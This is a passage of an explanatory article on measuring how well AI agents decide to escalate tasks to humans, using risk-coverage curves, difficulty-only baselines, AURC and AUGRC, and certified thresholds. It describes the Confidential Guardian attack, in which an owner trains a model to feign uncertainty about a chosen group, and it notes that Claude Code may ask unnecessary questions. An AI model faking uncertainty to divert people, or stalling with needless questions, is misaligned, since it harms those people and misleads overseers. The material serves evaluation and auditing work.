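Chow showed in 1970 that this slope equals the rejection threshold if the machine's probabilities are correct. Measuring the slope from outcomes doesn't require this assumption. The failure rate among escalated cases is the average of m over the coverage the agent gave up, from c to 1.

Let a review cost L and an error cost W, and assume for now that the human always gets the case right. The cost per case is (1 − c) · L + c · r(c) · W. Its slope with respect to coverage is m(c) · W − L, so escalating one more case saves money as long as m(c) exceeds L / W. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the matching result for single cases: if the agent's probabilities are accurate, escalating whenever the chance of error exceeds the labour cost divided by the error cost costs less than using any other threshold.

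Suppose one error is as bad as four reviews, so that escalation is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 25%. The risk-tracking agent then escalates more tasks than its first 20, and the additional tasks are less and less likely to fail.

| Tasks escalated | Failures caught | Escalated failure rate | Failure rate of the newest batch | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | 120 |
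| 20 | 18 | 90% | 90% | 68 |
| 30 | 22 | 73% | 40% | 62 |
| 40 | 24 | 60% | 20% | 64 |

At 40 escalations, the agent would have failed 60% of the tasks it handed over, twice the base rate. But the last ten reviews used ten units and saved only eight, so the owner should stop at about 30 escalations.

How much an owner loses to offloading depends heavily on the cost of a review. Under offloading, the marginal failure rate stays at 50% until all the hard tasks have been escalated. At these costs, each of those escalations saves more than it costs, and escalating all 50 hard tasks lowers the total cost to 70, close to the risk-tracking agent's lowest total. If a review cost 60% as much as an error, each offloaded task would lose money, but the risk-tracking agent's first 20 escalations would still save money.

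In practice, an evaluator estimates the marginal failure rate from cases just above and below the threshold, and the estimate is noisy. If the agent fails 16 of 40 such cases, the rate is 40% with a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If the agent gives no scores, the evaluator can estimate the rate by changing the instructions so that the agent escalates slightly more, then dividing the change in c · r by the change in coverage. This works only if the agent still escalates the tasks it escalated before.

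An agent's threshold for escalating may be far from the one its owner would choose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a stated accuracy with each decision and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-mini therefore behaved as if a review were 47% as bad as an error, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 9% as bad.

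### The difficulty-only baseline

An evaluator can test whether an agent is doing more than offloading by comparing it with a difficulty-only baseline, which offloads on purpose. The baseline escalates the hardest tasks first until its coverage equals the agent's. Many tasks may have the same difficulty rating, but Franc and colleagues show that a policy with a fixed coverage target can handle ties by accepting each tied case with the same probability. The baseline here therefore escalates each hard task with probability 0.4.

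At coverage 0.80, selective risk is 0.25 for the baseline and 0.15 for the risk-tracking agent. This ten-point gap is the agent's improvement over escalating on difficulty alone. It is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 tasks. Twenty hard tasks drawn at random would include between 7 and 13 failures about 95% of the time, giving the baseline a selective risk between 0.21 and 0.29.

Risk has to be compared at equal coverage. The baseline's risk is 0.10 at coverage 0.50, lower than the risk-tracking agent's 0.15 at coverage 0.80, but only because the baseline has sent 30 more tasks to a human.

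A baseline that uses only task difficulty can be hard to beat. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two Django repair tasks, which one agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but only 0.50 within either task. Its risk–coverage curve drops from 0.50 at full coverage to 0.10 at half coverage, even though it uses no information about individual runs. Larger collections have the same problem. In those the researchers studied, more than 99.93% of the success–failure pairs behind the AUROC compared different tasks or different models.

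The baseline doesn't need a record of past attempts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a model by Ge and colleagues that predicted success on unseen coding tasks from fixed features of the task, with an AUROC of 0.841. It reached 0.786 using the problem statement alone.

### Curves within difficulty bands

A second check is to draw a separate curve for each level of difficulty. The base failure rate on the 50 hard tasks is 50%. Offloading leaves the hard-task curve flat, since half of the escalated hard tasks would have failed, as would half of those kept. The risk-tracking agent would have failed 15 of the 17 hard tasks it escalated (88%), against 10 of the 33 it kept (30%). Among routine tasks, it would have failed all 3 it escalated and 2 of the 47 it kept. Difficulty cannot explain those three routine escalations, although three cases prove little by themselves.

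Within a broad difficulty band, an agent that escalates based on difficulty alone can seem to be tracking its own failure risk. Suppose the 50 hard tasks consist of 25 moderately hard ones, of which the agent would fail 8, and 25 very hard ones, of which it would fail 17. If it escalates only the very hard tasks, it would have failed 68% of what it escalates, compared with 50% for the whole band. The bands should therefore be as narrow as the data allow. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the narrowest possible band by comparing one model's repeated attempts at the same task.

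Separate curves can also reveal a group in which the classifier is wrong more often when it is more confident. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, drew accuracy–coverage curves for groups within five sets of images and texts. As the classifiers declined more cases, average accuracy rose on all five sets, but accuracy in the worst group fell on CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour. On a language task, cutting average coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next group's from 77% to 95%.

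These classifiers relied on cues that usually coincide with the right answer. In chest X-rays, for example, a drainage tube often accompanies fluid around the lung, so a model may miss the fluid in patients who have no tube yet. An agent could make the same mistake with a task that looks routine but has an unusual requirement, and its high confidence would keep it from escalating the task to a human.

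Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a reference that made the same number of right and wrong predictions at every threshold but spread them across the groups at random. The reference therefore had the same average curve as the classifier, and only the group curves could differ. The classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst groups. The difficulty-only baseline instead holds coverage fixed and lets average risk differ.

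### When hard tasks fail no more often than routine ones

Offloading lowers the risk–coverage curve only because the agent fails hard tasks more often. If the agent instead failed 15 of the 50 routine tasks and 15 of the 50 hard ones, the base failure rate would still be 0.30. Offloading 20 hard tasks would then remove 6 failures on average and leave 24 among the other 80 tasks, so selective risk would be 0.30. It would be the same at any other coverage, so the curve would be flat, as it is for random escalation, even though the agent escalated only hard tasks. A risk-tracking agent whose 20 escalations included 18 tasks it would have failed would still reach 0.15.

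An evaluator can build a test set from hard and routine tasks that the agent fails equally often. The evaluator must use separate runs to choose the tasks and to draw the curve. Otherwise the set will include hard tasks that the agent completed by luck, and the agent will fail more of them in later runs.

The same thing can happen without anyone designing it when an owner upgrades the model. If the new model completes most of the hard tasks but keeps escalating them, its escalation rate stays the same while its risk–coverage curve flattens.

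### Coverage in human hours

Coverage counts every case equally, but a human's time does not divide that way. Suppose an agent escalates 20 cases that take a person an hour each and keeps 80 that take ten minutes each. It has escalated 20% of the cases and 60% of the hours. Let hᵢ be the time that case i would take a human. Then

hour-weighted coverage = Σ hᵢ · 1[case i is kept] / Σ hᵢ,

which is 0.40 here, against an ordinary coverage of 0.80. A large gap between the two shows that the agent is handing over the long work. It doesn't show whether the agent would have failed it.

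If hard tasks in the 100-task example take an hour and routine ones take ten minutes, random escalation uses 11.7 human hours to catch 6 failures, or just under two hours per failure. Offloading uses 20 hours to catch 10, or exactly two hours each. By this measure offloading is slightly worse than choosing at random, even though it looked better on the ordinary curve. The risk-tracking agent uses 17.5 hours to catch 18, or 58 minutes each.

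The cost rule changes because L now differs between cases. If an error costs as much as 90 minutes of human time, a ten-minute task is worth escalating above an 11% chance of failure, and a one-hour task only above 67%. Offloading, at 50%, uses 20 hours of human time to prevent errors worth 15 hours. If errors on hard tasks also cost more, escalating those tasks can become worthwhile again, so the owner should estimate the costs of errors and human time for each kind of task.

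### Measuring difficulty independently

These comparisons all need a measure of difficulty that does not come from the agent's failures. If the evaluator labelled tasks "hard" because the agent had failed them, the difficulty-only baseline would be a perfect ranking that no agent could beat. The failure rates in the Django example have a milder form of this problem because they already reflect the agent's particular strengths and weaknesses, though they suit a study of whether monitors can tell one run from another.

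One independent measure of difficulty is how long a task would take a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks this way, regardless of how long the agent takes. Another measure is human test results. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty scores derived from secondary-school students' results using item response theory, a statistical method that rates questions from people's answers. Benchmark authors also sometimes assign difficulty tiers by hand.

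The failure rate of other agents on the same tasks is a more demanding baseline. It includes the effect of weaknesses that AI systems share and people don't, so if an agent's escalations predict its failures better than this baseline does, they reflect risks specific to that agent. The length of the agent's own run is a poor baseline, because the agent's trouble with the task may have made the run long.

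If the measure of difficulty is noisy, as rough human time estimates are, an agent can beat the baseline just by judging difficulty better, with no insight into its own failures. Evaluators should therefore try more than one measure and check whether the agent's advantage holds with each.

### Difficulty as evidence of risk

Difficulty is good evidence of risk. An agent that fails half of its hard tasks and a tenth of its routine ones should be more cautious with the hard ones. If chance decides which hard tasks it fails, nothing observable beforehand distinguishes those tasks from the hard ones it will complete, and escalating by difficulty is the best policy available. The agent will then tie with the difficulty-only baseline, however well it judges its own ability.

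Difficulty also has practical uses. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed saved runs under a fixed computing budget, choosing which tasks to spend computation on worked better than stopping runs that seemed to be failing. Stopping runs early helped only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, far above what the early monitors achieved.

The objection is right about whether an escalation is worth making. If reviews are cheap, escalating a task with a 50% chance of failure is sensible whatever prompted it, and the marginal failure rate is the test to apply. The baseline instead measures whether the agent's decision adds information. An owner who learns that it adds none can replace the agent's judgment with a fixed rule such as "send every migration to a human", which is easier to audit and change. The rule's weakness is that someone must revise it when the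 agent improves. An agent that appears to judge its own risk but really follows difficulty has the same weakness, and its owner may not know.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

To beat the baseline, an agent needs some signal of its own chance of failing, and the evidence is mixed on how much of this signal language models have. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Anthropic researchers trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before proposing an answer. The models did well, though their probabilities were less reliable on new kinds of task. But a model could make such predictions just by recognising hard questions. Later researchers checked this by having one model predict another's results, and *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) found that Mistral models often predicted the correctness of LLaMA models'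 answers better than the LLaMA models did themselves.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two large models to predict which questions in a broad multiple-choice exam Llama3-70B would get right, without showing them its answers. Llama3-70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with 78.2% accuracy. However, Llama3-70B answers about 78% of the exam correctly, so a predictor that always output "correct" would have scored about as well.

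Their results on ranking are more persuasive. A small model trained on the records of eight models ranked Gemma3-27B's answers with an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.811 for a model trained only on Gemma's record. In a separate test with selective risk held to 5%, the shared predictor allowed 30% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence did. Much of what predicts one model's errors evidently predicts many other models' errors too.

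A model's own activations sometimes predict its failures better than another model's activations do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On full test sets, probes on another model's activations generally did about as well as probes on the model's own. The researchers suspected this was because the models they compared were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of the questions, so they scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The main experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same overall pattern.

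An evaluator could adapt this idea to escalation. Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks, and each fails ten that the other completes. If the first agent escalates based on general difficulty, it should escalate about equally often on both sets of ten. If it escalates based on its own risk of failure, it should escalate more of the ten it would have failed. The evaluator would need to run each task several times, because the agents' results can also differ by luck.

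Lugoloobi and colleagues also used probes to compare the two signals on the competition problems. The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the students' difficulty ranking, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the researchers raised the model's reasoning effort. Part of the gap may be measurement noise, because they estimated that model's success rate from five attempts per problem. In an earlier paper, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), Lugoloobi and Russell also found that activations reflected human difficulty ratings better than ratings derived from language models' results.

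Although the probe for the model's own success was the weaker signal, it predicted the model's failures better than the students' difficulty scores did at every level of reasoning effort. The model still wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. An agent that took its own long reasoning as a reason to ask for help would therefore be offloading problems it could solve, and would do so more as its abilities diverged from human ones.

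These studies tested models on single questions and short programming problems, not on long tasks. During a long task, an agent also encounters failed tests and tool errors, which provide evidence about its run that a probe of the initial question could not detect.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's deployment data on its coding agent, Claude Code, include no forced attempts. In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments.

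The warning deserves more weight than the ratio because both agents in the 100-task example escalate far more often when the work is hard. The risk-tracking agent escalates 34% of hard tasks and 6% of routine ones, while the offloading agent escalates 40% of hard tasks and no routine ones. Only outcomes within each level of complexity can distinguish the two, and Anthropic's figures do not include what would have happened if Claude Code had continued without asking. Claude also rated the complexity of the tasks, so the measure of difficulty was not independent of the system under study.

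Claude also classified the stops by reason, and 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. A missing password has little to do with ability, and a ranking by difficulty would not identify it. An evaluator should analyse such stops separately from those in which the agent doubts that it can do the work.

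A comparison over time would be more informative. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. We would expect this if reliance on people follows the risk of failure. But the intervention figure covers all sessions, not just those with the hardest tasks, and it counts interventions by people rather than questions from Claude.

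### Abstention as a pretext

A system's owner can also make it decline cases for reasons unrelated to risk. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about that group, then sends those applicants into a slow review process. The researchers built such an attack and tested it on five datasets, where it lowered the model's confidence on the chosen group but barely changed its accuracy.

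In the credit data, the target group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan. The altered model was wrong about 6.3% of them and 8.2% of applicants overall. If the lender declined exactly this group, the failure rate among escalated cases would be below the base rate and the risk–coverage curve would lie above the flat line, which would reveal the scheme.

The curve would not reveal the same trick on their income data. The target there was married people in professional jobs, for whom the model was wrong about 24% of the time, compared with 15% overall. Declining to predict for all of them would lower selective risk from 15.1% to about 14.3%, so the curve would fall even though the model declines these people because its owner chose them.

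Rabanser and colleagues detect the attack by comparing confidence with accuracy, since a model that is right 76% of the time about a group should not report much less confidence than that. On the income data, the attack raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.011 to 0.023. The check works only if the auditor's test cases include enough of the targeted group, and a gap can also arise by accident. If an agent reports no confidence, an auditor can check whether it also escalated other cases with a similar failure rate on forced attempts.

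## Summary numbers and how far to trust them

An evaluator who has a score and an outcome for every case can draw the whole curve. To compare a dozen agents or scores, evaluators usually reduce each curve to one number. The common summary numbers measure different things, so two of them can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders.

### The area under the curve

AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed it because researchers had no agreed way to compare confidence scores. For n cases, no two of which share a score,

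AURC = (1/n) · Σ r(k/n), for k = 1 to n.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same formula for language models. In the ten-case list from the first section, the ten selective risks add up to 1.886, so AURC is 0.189. Franc and colleagues point out that AURC is the expected risk if someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. Most owners will run an agent at one coverage or in a narrow range, so AURC includes long stretches of the curve they will never use.

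AURC also mixes how often the agent fails with how well the score ranks its failures. A random ranking has an expected AURC of e, the base failure rate. The lowest possible area is the one under the perfect curve from the first section:

∫ [1 − (1 − e)/c] dc from 1 − e to 1 = e + (1 − e) · ln(1 − e).

For e = 0.4, this comes to 0.094. The integral assumes a large test set. With ten cases, the exact sum for a perfect ranking is (1/7 + 2/8 + 3/9 + 4/10)/10 = 0.113. With the 10,000 images Geifman and colleagues had, the sum and the integral agreed to within 0.0001.

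Excess AURC subtracts this best possible value, which leaves 0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076 for the ten cases. Geifman and colleagues intended the subtraction to make different problems comparable, but it only partly does so. A random ranking is equally useless whether the agent fails 10% or 40% of its tasks, yet its excess AURC, which is −(1 − e) · ln(1 − e) by the integral formula, is 0.095 in the first case and 0.306 in the second.

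Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, fix this by also dividing by the distance between random and perfect. Their relative AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, and the ten-case list has 0.26. They used it to compare uncertainty scores for a system that identifies molecules from mass spectra by predicting a molecule's structural features and then finding the best match in a list of candidates. Ranking cases by uncertainty about which candidate was right gave a relative AURC of 0.35, while ranking them by uncertainty about the features gave 0.92, hardly better than random. Being confident about the features helps little when several candidates share them. Likewise, an evaluator who asks an agent for its confidence should ask about the outcome that will count as a failure, rather than about an earlier step.

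### AUROC and AUGRC

The ten-case list has six successes and four failures, which make 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The success ranks higher in 20 of them, so AUROC, the share of pairs in the right order, is 20/24, or 0.83.

AUROC compares only successes with failures, so it does not depend on how many of each there are. An agent that fails 4% of its tasks and one that fails 40% can both have an AUROC of 0.83, although their owners face very different risks. AUROC is therefore a reasonable test of whether a score contains any information, but a poor way to judge if an agent is ready to work alone.

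AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve, was designed by Traub and colleagues to reflect both the failure rate and the ranking. It replaces selective risk with c · r(c), the kept failures as a share of all cases, and averages that over coverage. In the ten-case list this share climbs from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.12, which matches the closed form that Traub and colleagues derive:

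AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · (1 − e) · e + e²/2 = 0.04 + 0.08.

The 0.08 is the lowest AUGRC that any ranking could reach at this failure rate, and the four pairs in the wrong order add the other 0.04. An AUGRC of 0.12 means that, averaged over all coverage levels, 12% of all cases are failures that the agent keeps. The agent that fails only 4% of its tasks has the same AUROC but an AUGRC of 0.007.

| Summary | Ten-case list | Perfect ranking | Random ranking (expected) |
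|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.189 | 0.113 | 0.40 |
| Excess AURC | 0.076 | 0 | 0.287 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AUGRC | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Risk at coverage 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Largest coverage with risk at most 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

### How much a confident failure should count

Traub and colleagues' main objection to AURC is that it gives too much weight to failures with high scores. A failure ranked in place t raises the selective risk by 1/k at every point from k = t onwards, so it adds

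(1/n) · Σ 1/k, for k = t to n

to AURC. With ten cases, a failure ranked first adds 0.293 and one ranked last adds 0.01. In AUGRC the same failures add 0.10 and 0.01, before a small correction of 0.005 each for joining the points with straight lines. The difference is clearer when a failure moves down by one place. AUGRC always falls by 1/n², wherever the move happens. AURC falls by 1/(n · t), so moving a failure from first place to second improves it nine times as much as moving one from ninth to tenth.

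The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) proves that in an unlimited population, AURC is a weighted failure rate. Each case has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower scores. The weights average 1, but a case in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one at the edge of the top 1% has 4.6, and one at the edge of the top 0.1% has 6.9. In AUGRC, no case can have more than twice the average weight.

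As a result, an agent can have a higher failure rate and worse ranking than another agent and still have the better AURC. Here are two agents with ten tasks each.

| | Places of the failures | Base failure rate | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1, 9, 10 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| Agent B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.307 | 0.200 |

Agent B fails more often than agent A and its score ranks no better than chance, but its AURC is lower because agent A's score ranked one failure as its most confident case.

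To see whether this matters in practice, Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of the six. The order under each metric was stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so noise in the test data does not explain the changes. The choice of metric therefore affects which score ranks best. Which metric an owner should prefer depends on how they will use the agent.

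An owner who plans to start with the safest 30% of tasks should prefer agent B, which fails none of them, to agent A, which fails one in three. At coverage 0.8, agent A is far better, with a selective risk of 0.125 against 0.50. A metric that weights confident failures heavily suits the cautious owner. It also suits any setting where nobody will review high-confidence work, because no practical threshold would catch those failures. AUGRC better suits an owner who expects to keep most tasks. If part of the coverage range is irrelevant, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area only over the rest.

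Grading errors are another reason to be cautious with AURC. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found that one classifier had a worse AURC than another even though it made fewer errors and ranked them better. Four confident failures, out of its 446, produced the peaks in its risk–coverage curve up to a coverage of about 0.27. The pictures behind the most confident failures were ambiguous or mislabeled. Test suites for agents contain similar mistakes, such as a hidden test that rejects a valid repair. An evaluator should check the few most confident failures by hand before trusting an AURC.

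### Risk at a single operating point

An owner who already knows what coverage or risk the business can accept does not need the area under the curve. Risk at fixed coverage is the height of the curve at one point. Coverage at fixed risk is the largest share of cases the agent can keep without exceeding a risk cap. Because real curves are jagged, the evaluator has to search the whole curve for that largest share. In the ten-case list, risk exceeds a cap of 0.2 at coverage 0.4 but is back within it at 0.5 and 0.6.

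A model can have a good AURC and still perform badly at a particular coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested six language models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, using a separate model to check the evidence and supply the confidence. Flan-T5 got 44% of the questions wrong and had an AURC of 0.389, which is below its overall error rate and so suggests that the confidence score helps. At coverage 0.8, however, 46.3% of the answers it kept were wrong. By the formula for the escalated failure rate, only about 35% of the declined answers were wrong, so an owner at that coverage would have done better to decline at random. All six models had an AURC below their overall error rate but a higher risk at coverage 0.8 than at full coverage.

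### Calibration is a different property

A score is calibrated if, among the cases where the agent states 80% confidence, it succeeds on 80% of them. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts cases into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate. An agent that fails 40% of its tasks and states 60% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for choosing which tasks to escalate.

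Improving calibration can leave the curve almost unchanged, because the curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes a research assistant whose stated confidence was far too high. Its developers corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which rescales them without reversing the order of any two cases. The calibration error fell from 0.325 to 0.164, while AURC fell only from 0.079 to 0.076. Calibration matters when an owner applies a cost rule directly to stated probabilities, for example by escalating every task with a chance of failure above 25%, but an owner who sets the threshold from observed outcomes needs only the ranking.

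### Ties and incompatible definitions

When many cases share a confidence value, software that ignores the ties can return very different areas depending on how it orders the tied cases. Suppose the agent in the ten-case list had reported 95% on its first six tasks, with one failure, and 60% on the other four, with three failures. If the software lists successes before failures within each group, AURC is 0.129. If it lists failures first, AURC is 0.396, about as high as random ranking would give.

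The remedy is to average over all orders of the tied cases. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives the formula. If a tied group of g cases contains b failures, and t cases with a failures rank above it, the expected risk after accepting j cases from the group is

(a + j · b/g) / (t + j).

It gives an AURC of 0.232 for the two groups here. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) gets a close approximation by breaking ties at random 50 times and averaging the results.

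Many researchers instead use standard software that joins the available points with straight lines. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) traced this practice through published code and found that it makes results look too good when stated confidence takes only a few values. In the example, the line between coverage 0.6 and 1 gives a risk of 0.283 at coverage 0.8. If the owner reached that coverage by accepting a random half of the tied tasks, the risk would be 0.3125. Without randomizing, the owner cannot reach that coverage.

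Two papers may also report different quantities under the same name. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the area by the width of the coverage range, which makes it slightly larger. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) starts at coverage 0.1 and measures the area under accuracy instead of risk, so higher is better. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* tried to reproduce an earlier study that reported the same AURC, 0.311, for two signals: a yes-or-no flag that passed 221 of 300 chains of reasoning, and a finer count that also ranked the 79 chains the flag had failed. Areas over the full curve would normally differ. Stopping at the flag's coverage of 73.7% would explain the match, but a perfect ranking would score only about 0.01 over that range, and the earlier study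 gave 0.068. It remains unclear how the earlier study calculated its areas, so the reproduction computed them over both ranges.

Comparing a reported AURC with the best possible value is a quick check for such problems. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, Abdaljalil and colleagues' six models were right about 40% of the time, so even a perfect ranking would give an AURC of 0.229 to 0.238, depending on the model. The reported values run from 0.221 to 0.228, each below its model's minimum. Those areas probably leave out part of the coverage range or join widely spaced points, and comparing them with areas from another paper would be misleading.

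### Sampling error

With 200 test tasks, the curve's value at coverage 0.1 comes from only 20 of them. If the agent fails none of those 20, the estimated risk is zero, but an agent with a true failure rate of 14% would still get that result one time in twenty.

AURC gives the most weight to this unreliable end. Each case's weight depends on its rank in the whole population, which a test set can only estimate, and Zhou and colleagues derive the typical error in that weight. In a sample of 100, the middle case has a weight of 0.69 with a typical error of about 0.10, and the second most confident case has a weight of 4.19 with a typical error of about 0.80. Small samples also give too much weight to low-confidence cases. A good confidence score puts the failures there, so small samples tend to make good scores look worse than they are. An AURC from 50 tasks is therefore not comparable with one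 from 5,000. Zhou and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n). Going from 100 cases to 400 reduces that bound to 57% of its former size, while the typical error of a simple average would halve.

All of this assumes independent cases, and repeated runs of one task are not independent. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tasks ten times each. If 60% of the variation in outcomes lies between tasks, the 500 runs estimate the failure rate only as precisely as

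500 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) ≈ 78

independent runs would. More tasks would help far more than more runs. Jürgens and colleagues' data have the same structure, since their 17,556 test spectra come from just 2,998 molecules.

To get a reliable margin of error, the evaluator can resample whole tasks. The computer draws 50 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all ten runs of each, recomputes the summary, and repeats this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. When comparing two scores, the evaluator should use the same draws for both, because luck in the choice of tasks then largely cancels out. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) resamples whole videos this way and notes that the intervals describe the sampled videos and do not extend to future models. Similarly, an interval for three agents does not apply to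 a fourth.

Pooling predictions can distort a summary number even when there is plenty of data. The Pap smear study trained five versions of its classifier and adjusted each one's confidence scale separately. A curve drawn from the combined predictions mixes the five scales, so the area under it can differ appreciably from the average of the areas under the five separate curves. An evaluator who merges logs from several agents, or from one agent before and after a prompt change, will have the same problem.

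### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

When an owner picks the threshold where the curve looks best, the observed risk there is too low, because this selects for thresholds that did well by chance on the test cases. Suppose the score is worthless and the agent's true failure rate is 20% at every threshold. A threshold that keeps 50 tasks will show a risk of 14% or less about 19% of the time, and an owner who tries many thresholds has many chances to find one that does. For this reason, *ShiftGuard* describes its fixed-coverage results as facts about the test ranking, not as certified thresholds for deployment.

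Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows for this luck. The owner chooses a maximum risk r\* and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, then collects m new cases with known outcomes and sorts them by score. The procedure runs a binary search instead of trying every threshold. It first tests the threshold that keeps half the cases, then keeps more if the result is safe and fewer if it is not, halving the step each time. This takes k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ tests.

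At each threshold, the owner counts the n cases kept and the f failures among them, and solves

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, summed over j = 0 to f

for b. The left side is the probability of seeing f or fewer failures if the true risk were b. The solution is therefore the risk at which a result this good would be a fluke of probability δ/k, and the owner treats b as an upper limit on the true risk. Dividing δ by k pays for the search, since each test gets only its share of the permitted chance of error. If b is below r\*, the threshold is safe.

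Take 1,000 test tasks, a maximum risk of 10%, and δ = 0.05. The search needs ten tests, so each one uses 0.005.

| Test | Tasks kept | Failures | Observed risk | Upper limit b | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 6.8% | keep more |
| 2 | 750 | 66 | 8.8% | 11.8% | keep fewer |
| 3 | 625 | 38 | 6.1% | 9.0% | keep more |
| 4 | 687 | 50 | 7.3% | 10.2% | keep fewer |
| … | | | | | |
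| 10 | 674 | 47 | 7.0% | 9.9% | stop |

The owner can deploy with the threshold that kept 674 tasks and state, with 95% confidence, that the selective risk is at most 9.9%. Someone who looked only at observed risk would have kept more than 750 tasks, so the guarantee reduces coverage by at least 8 points. The reduction is larger with small test sets. Even if the agent failed none of the tasks it kept, the owner would need 51 kept tasks to guarantee a risk of at most 10% at this setting, and 528 to guarantee at most 1%.

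After the first test, each threshold depends on the earlier counts, and dividing δ by k does not fully correct for this. A stricter owner can write down a short list of thresholds before looking at any outcomes and divide δ by the number of thresholds on it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv checked the procedure by choosing thresholds on half of their held-out images and measuring risk on the other half, with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, risk was higher on the second half than on the first for five of the six targets, which is the optimism described above. Risk on the second half stayed below the guaranteed limit for all six targets, and for the other 32 combinations of target, network and dataset they report.

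Jürgens and colleagues applied the same procedure to molecules and also stayed within every target. When the system only had to place the right molecule among its top 20 candidates, and the owner would accept a 50% miss rate, it could keep up to 87% of the spectra. When the first candidate had to be right, the system failed on about 87% of spectra, and the procedure could certify only a small part of them. No ranking can avoid this when an agent fails most of its tasks, because there are few successes to keep.

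The binomial formula treats every case as an independent trial, but spectra from one molecule are not independent, and neither are ten runs of one task. An agent's owner should use one run per task in the calculation. When splitting the data for a check, the owner should keep all runs of a task in the same half, or the fresh half will contain tasks already used to set the threshold.

### When the cases change

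The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. If that changes, the guarantee can fail even if the agent and the threshold stay the same. Suppose 80% of the tasks an agent keeps are routine ones that it fails 2% of the time, and 20% are unusual ones that it fails 15% of the time. Its selective risk is 4.6%. If customers start sending more unusual work and the kept tasks split evenly between the two kinds, the risk rises to 8.5%. An owner with a certified limit of 5% couldn't tell from the escalation log that the risk had passed it, because the log doesn't record outcomes.

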